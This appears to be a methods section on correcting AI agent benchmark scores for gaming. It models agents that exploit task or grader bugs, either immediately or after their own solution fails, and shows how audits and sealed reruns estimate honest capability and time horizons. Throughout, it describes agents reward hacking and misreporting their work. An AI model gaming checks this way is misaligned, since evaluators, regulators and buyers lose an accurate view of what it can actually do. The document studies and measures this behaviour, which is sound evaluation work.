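An audit estimates how many passes an agent earned honestly, and sealed reruns help estimate how many of the others it could have earned. Combining the two takes care because a rerun doesn't quite measure the counterfactual pass rate q.

### A model of one attempt

Let p be the chance that the agent passes a task when it works honestly, which an IRT curve or METR's time-horizon curve can predict from the task's difficulty. If the task has an exploit, the agent goes straight for it with probability u. Otherwise it works honestly first and, if its own solution fails, turns to the exploit with probability v. The exploit succeeds with probability w. On a secure task, u and v are both zero. Then

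P(honest pass) = (1 − u) × p

P(gamed pass) = w × [u + (1 − u)(1 − p)v]

All other attempts fail. The audit flags some passes of both kinds:

P(flagged pass) = sensitivity × P(gamed pass) + (1 − specificity) × P(honest pass)

The table shows the expected results of 100 attempts at an easy task and a hard one, with u = 0.3, v = 0.5 and an exploit that always works.

| Task | Honest passes | Gamed passes | Fails | q |
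|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (p = 0.9) | 63 | 33.5 | 3.5 | 0.81 |
| Hard (p = 0.2) | 14 | 58 | 28 | 0.10 |

The agent has the same habits on both tasks, but it games the hard one more often because its own work fails more often there. If u and v also rise with difficulty, the difference will be larger.

The values of q come from

q = p × u / [u + (1 − u)(1 − p)v]

The fraction after p is the share of gamed passes in which the agent went straight for the exploit. The other gamed passes followed a failed solution, so they would have been fails without the exploit, assuming the agent had no time for another try. A sealed rerun is a fresh attempt, so the rerun pass rate estimates p. The evaluator then gets q by multiplying that rate by the share of gamed passes that began with the exploit. On the hard task, 20% of reruns would pass, but q is only 0.10.

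Each part of the model draws on different data and leaves something to assume:

| Part | Data | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Honest chance of passing, p | Honest attempts at similar tasks, and sealed reruns | Closing the exploit doesn't make honest work harder |
| Whether a task is exploitable | Transcripts and deliberate attacks | No undiscovered exploit affects the score |
| Gaming first (u) or after failing (v) | The order of events in transcripts | The transcript shows when the honest work failed |
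| Sensitivity and specificity | Hand-labelled passes | The error rates hold for this agent and these tasks |

### A worked estimate

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at each of 200 tasks and passes 840 of the 1,200 attempts, or 70%. The audit flags 252 passes. After correcting for the audit's error rates, the evaluator estimates that 560 passes were honest (46.7% of attempts) and 280 were gamed (23.3%). Without reruns, honest capability could be anywhere from 46.7% to 70%.

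The evaluator selects 60 gamed passes, each on a different task, and repeats those tasks with the exploits closed. The agent passes 24 of them. If the transcripts show that it had gone straight for the exploit every time, q is 24/60, or 0.40, with a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.53. The estimate of honest capability is

46.7% + 0.40 × 23.3% = 56%

The ends of the interval for q give estimates of 53% and 59%, so the 60 reruns narrowed the range from 23 points to about six. Using another agent's value of q would have been risky, because the 0.74 implied by Cursor's rerun of Opus 4.8 would have given an estimate of 64%, above that range.

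A person should confirm that each selected pass was gamed before the evaluator reruns the task. With the audit's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95, about 28 of the 252 flagged passes are false alarms. If the agent passes the tasks behind those false alarms 90% of the time, and the evaluator samples from all the flagged passes without this check, the measured q will be about 0.46 instead of 0.40.

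### Which errors widen the range most

The interval from 53% to 59% accounts only for random variation in the reruns. The next table varies one source of error at a time and keeps everything else at the example's values.

| Source of error | Range for honest capability |
|---|---|
| Chance in the 60 reruns | 53% to 59% |
| Audit error rates measured on 50 gamed and 100 honest passes | 53% to 59% |
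| Audit error rates known only roughly (sensitivity 0.6 to 0.9, specificity 0.90 to 0.99) | 49% to 60% |
| Chance in the choice of tasks and in the attempts | 50% to 62% |
| Unknown share of gamed passes that followed a failed solution | 47% to 56% |

The audit's errors enter through g, the share of passes that are gamed, because

honest capability = pass rate × [1 − g(1 − q)]

With a pass rate of 70% and q = 0.40, each extra percentage point in g lowers the estimate by 0.42 points.

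The choice of tasks widens the range most. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,200 attempts give about as much information as 240 independent ones, for a margin of about six points either way. This margin applies if the score is meant to predict results on other tasks of the same kind. If it only has to describe these 200 tasks, chance adds roughly one point.

Errors from independent sources partly cancel, so the evaluator can combine their margins by adding the squares and taking the square root. Combining the margins for chance in the reruns, the measured audit error rates and the choice of tasks gives a range of about 49% to 63%. If the errors are skewed, a better method is to draw each uncertain quantity at random from its plausible values and recalculate the estimate, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range covering the middle 95% of the results.

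The estimate also depends on what share of the gamed passes followed a failed solution. If half did, q is 0.20 and the estimate falls to 51%. If all did, q is zero and the estimate is 46.7%. More reruns of the gamed passes can't reveal this share, so an evaluator who can't determine it from transcripts should report the range of estimates separately from the sampling error.

The reruns also leave out the gamed passes that the audit missed, about 56 in this example. The estimate would be 54% if the agent could have earned none of those passes honestly, and 59% if it could have earned all of them.

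### Time horizons

A time horizon requires a separate value of q for the longest tasks. In the simplified suite used earlier, the agent passes 85% of attempts at one-hour tasks and makes 30 attempts at five 16-hour tasks. Suppose 12 of those 30 attempts are honest passes and another 12, which are all the attempts at two of the tasks, are gamed passes. The table shows the horizon for different values of q. It includes the 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

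| q on the two gamed tasks | Adjusted pass rate on long tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 9.5 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 0.29 | 52% | 18 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 0.40 | 56% | 25 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 0.53 | 61% | 43 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 1 | 80% | about a million hours | 16 hours |

The interval for q that left six points of uncertainty in the pass rate leaves the 50% horizon anywhere between 18 and 43 hours. Even that range is too narrow, because it applies a q averaged over 60 tasks to the two long ones. Repeated attempts at a task usually agree, so the agent will probably pass all or none of the reruns on each long task. The horizon could then come out at 9.5 hours if the agent can do neither task, 37 hours if it can do one, or about a million hours if it can do both. Repeating those two tasks a hundred times would show which case is true, but not how the agent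 does on other 16-hour tasks.

The difficulty predates the latest models. *How to game the METR plot* suggested that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, because only 14 tasks in METR's suite fell in a key range of a few hours. In March 2026, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

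Unless q is close to 1, the 80% horizon is much steadier in the table because the one-hour tasks largely determine it. But METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Reporting both horizons would show readers how much of the uncertainty comes from the longest tasks.

Errors in the human completion times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 25-hour estimate between 11 and 58 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's own correction for noisy times would lower Opus 4.6's by a similar proportion.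 The doubling time, or how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. But gaming could change the trend as well as the individual horizons, because it has varied so much from one model to the next.

### Choosing which attempts to rerun

Repeating a random sample of all attempts is the simplest design, but matching the precision of the 60 targeted reruns would take about 1,130 random ones, nearly the whole suite again. This is because most of the random reruns would repeat attempts whose status was never in doubt.

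An evaluator can get by with fewer runs by repeating only the attempts at tasks known to have an exploit, including attempts where the agent didn't use it. If the evaluator repeats only tasks on which the agent gamed, the estimate can still be too high. An agent that games only after failing won't game a task where it happened to succeed every time, so those lucky results would stay in the score.

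When the budget allows rerunning only a sample of the gamed passes, the evaluator should spread the sample over as many tasks as possible. If the 60 reruns had covered ten tasks six times each, with a correlation of 0.8 between attempts at the same task, they would have provided about as much information as 12 independent reruns. The interval for q would widen to 0.18–0.67, and the range for honest capability to 51–62%.

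It also helps to put more reruns where the outcome is uncertain. Suppose 200 of the 280 gamed passes are on hard tasks with a q of 0.2 and the other 80 are on easy tasks with a q of 0.9. The average is still 0.40. The best division for a pass rate is proportional to

number of gamed passes × √[q(1 − q)]

so 46 reruns should go to the hard tasks and 14 to the easy ones. This reduces the margin from 2.9 points to 2.2. The evaluator doesn't know q in advance, but a few trial reruns in each group are enough for a rough division.

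To estimate a horizon, the evaluator should start with the longest gamed tasks. In the simplified suite with q = 0.40, one extra percentage point on the 16-hour tasks raises the 50% horizon by more than two hours, while one extra point on the one-hour tasks lowers it by about half an hour. There are also only 30 long attempts, so each one counts for 3.3 points.

### Matching the figure to the decision

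A developer or regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold should look at the upper end of the range. If the threshold were a 60% pass rate on the example suite, the estimate of 56% would be below it, but the model could still have crossed it because the range runs from 49% to 63%. The upper end should also allow for things that hide ability, such as graders that reject correct work and attempts wasted on failed exploits.

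Even a carefully calculated upper end applies only to tasks like those in the suite, and correcting for gaming can't produce an upper limit when the suite is too easy. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR couldn't establish a bound. METR judged from the available evidence that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

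A company buying a coding agent needs the expected honest score, 56% here, if its own work offers no exploits. If the company relies on weak automated tests, the agent may game them. The agent would then solve the task honestly in only 46.7% of attempts, and in another 23.3% it would pass the tests without doing the intended work. Ideally the buyer would look at the numbers for both cases, and reweight the estimate if its tasks are harder or easier than those in the suite.

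A ranking should test every model on the same tasks, with the same budget, closed exploits and audit standard, but q can differ between models. Suppose a second agent never games and has an honest score of 54%. It ranks above the first agent if gamed passes count as failures (54% against 46.7%), but below it if the evaluator uses the measured q (54% against 56%). The order changes at q = (54 − 46.7)/23.3, or about 0.31. The evaluator should report a tie because the interval for q, 0.29 to 0.53, includes that value.

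Small differences would be unreliable even without gaming. Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified in which single-run scores varied by up to six points depending on the run chosen. METR notes that errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than errors in their individual horizons, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but it still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Gaming weakens this advantage of comparisons, because two models with similar abilities can game very different tasks.

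### How evaluators report gaming now

In its standard process, METR flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged attempts and make the final decision on any score changes. This should remove many false alarms, but reviewers who see only flagged attempts can't catch gaming that wasn't flagged, so the remaining errors tend to make scores too high.

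METR publishes a public model's time horizon once it has an estimate it can defend. It warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and cites limited capacity as one reason for gaps. Waiting for a defensible estimate keeps weak figures off the chart, but if gaming makes estimates hard to defend, the chart could omit the models that game most.

METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol under all three scoring rules, so readers can see how much the results depend on the choice of rule. It defined cheating for its suite as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. The results don't include a measured q, so readers can't tell which of the three figures is closest to the truth.

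The title of METR's November capability update, by Kinniment and colleagues, refers to the growing difficulty of measurement. Alongside its results, the update includes robustness checks and appendices on task difficulty and time-horizon diagnostics. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published the same month, leads with judgements instead of a single score. METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a questionnaire answered by Anthropic, an interview with a researcher, and one task in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. Using several kinds of evidence makes the conclusion less dependent on one task suite, but harder for outsiders to recalculate. Some of the evidence also came from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

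Poolside repairs the tasks before using a judge to check the runs, which leaves less to correct. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* compares the two models' results with those of competitors such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison is fair only if the competitors' scores also come from repaired tasks.

Sediqin and colleagues leave the original score unchanged and report four checks beside it: whether the benchmark's own grader reproduces the result, whether the agent earned the pass, whether it described its work truthfully, and whether the result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs. On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks, as did 42.2% of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench. These figures don't estimate honest capability, because an honest pass fails the checks if the agent sometimes fails the same task. Instability was the main reason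 for rejection on Terminal-Bench. Reporting the checks separately is still useful, because a reader interested in capability can ignore the truthfulness check, which may matter a great deal to a buyer.

### What a report should state

- The number of tasks and attempts, the raw pass rate, and the estimated shares of honest and gamed passes.
- What counted as gaming, and how the evaluator treated doubtful cases and unsuccessful attempts to game.
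- The audit's error rates, and the agents and tasks on which the evaluator measured them.
- Which exploits the evaluator closed, how many reruns covered how many tasks, and the resulting q with its interval.
- How often the agent turned to an exploit only after its own solution had failed.
- The estimate of honest capability, with sampling error and the effect of untested assumptions shown separately.
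- The results with all gamed passes counted as failures and as successes, so that readers can apply their own q.
- For a time horizon, the results on each of the longest tasks and which of those the agent gamed.
- The prompt, agent software and budget, and any evidence or editing that came from the developer.
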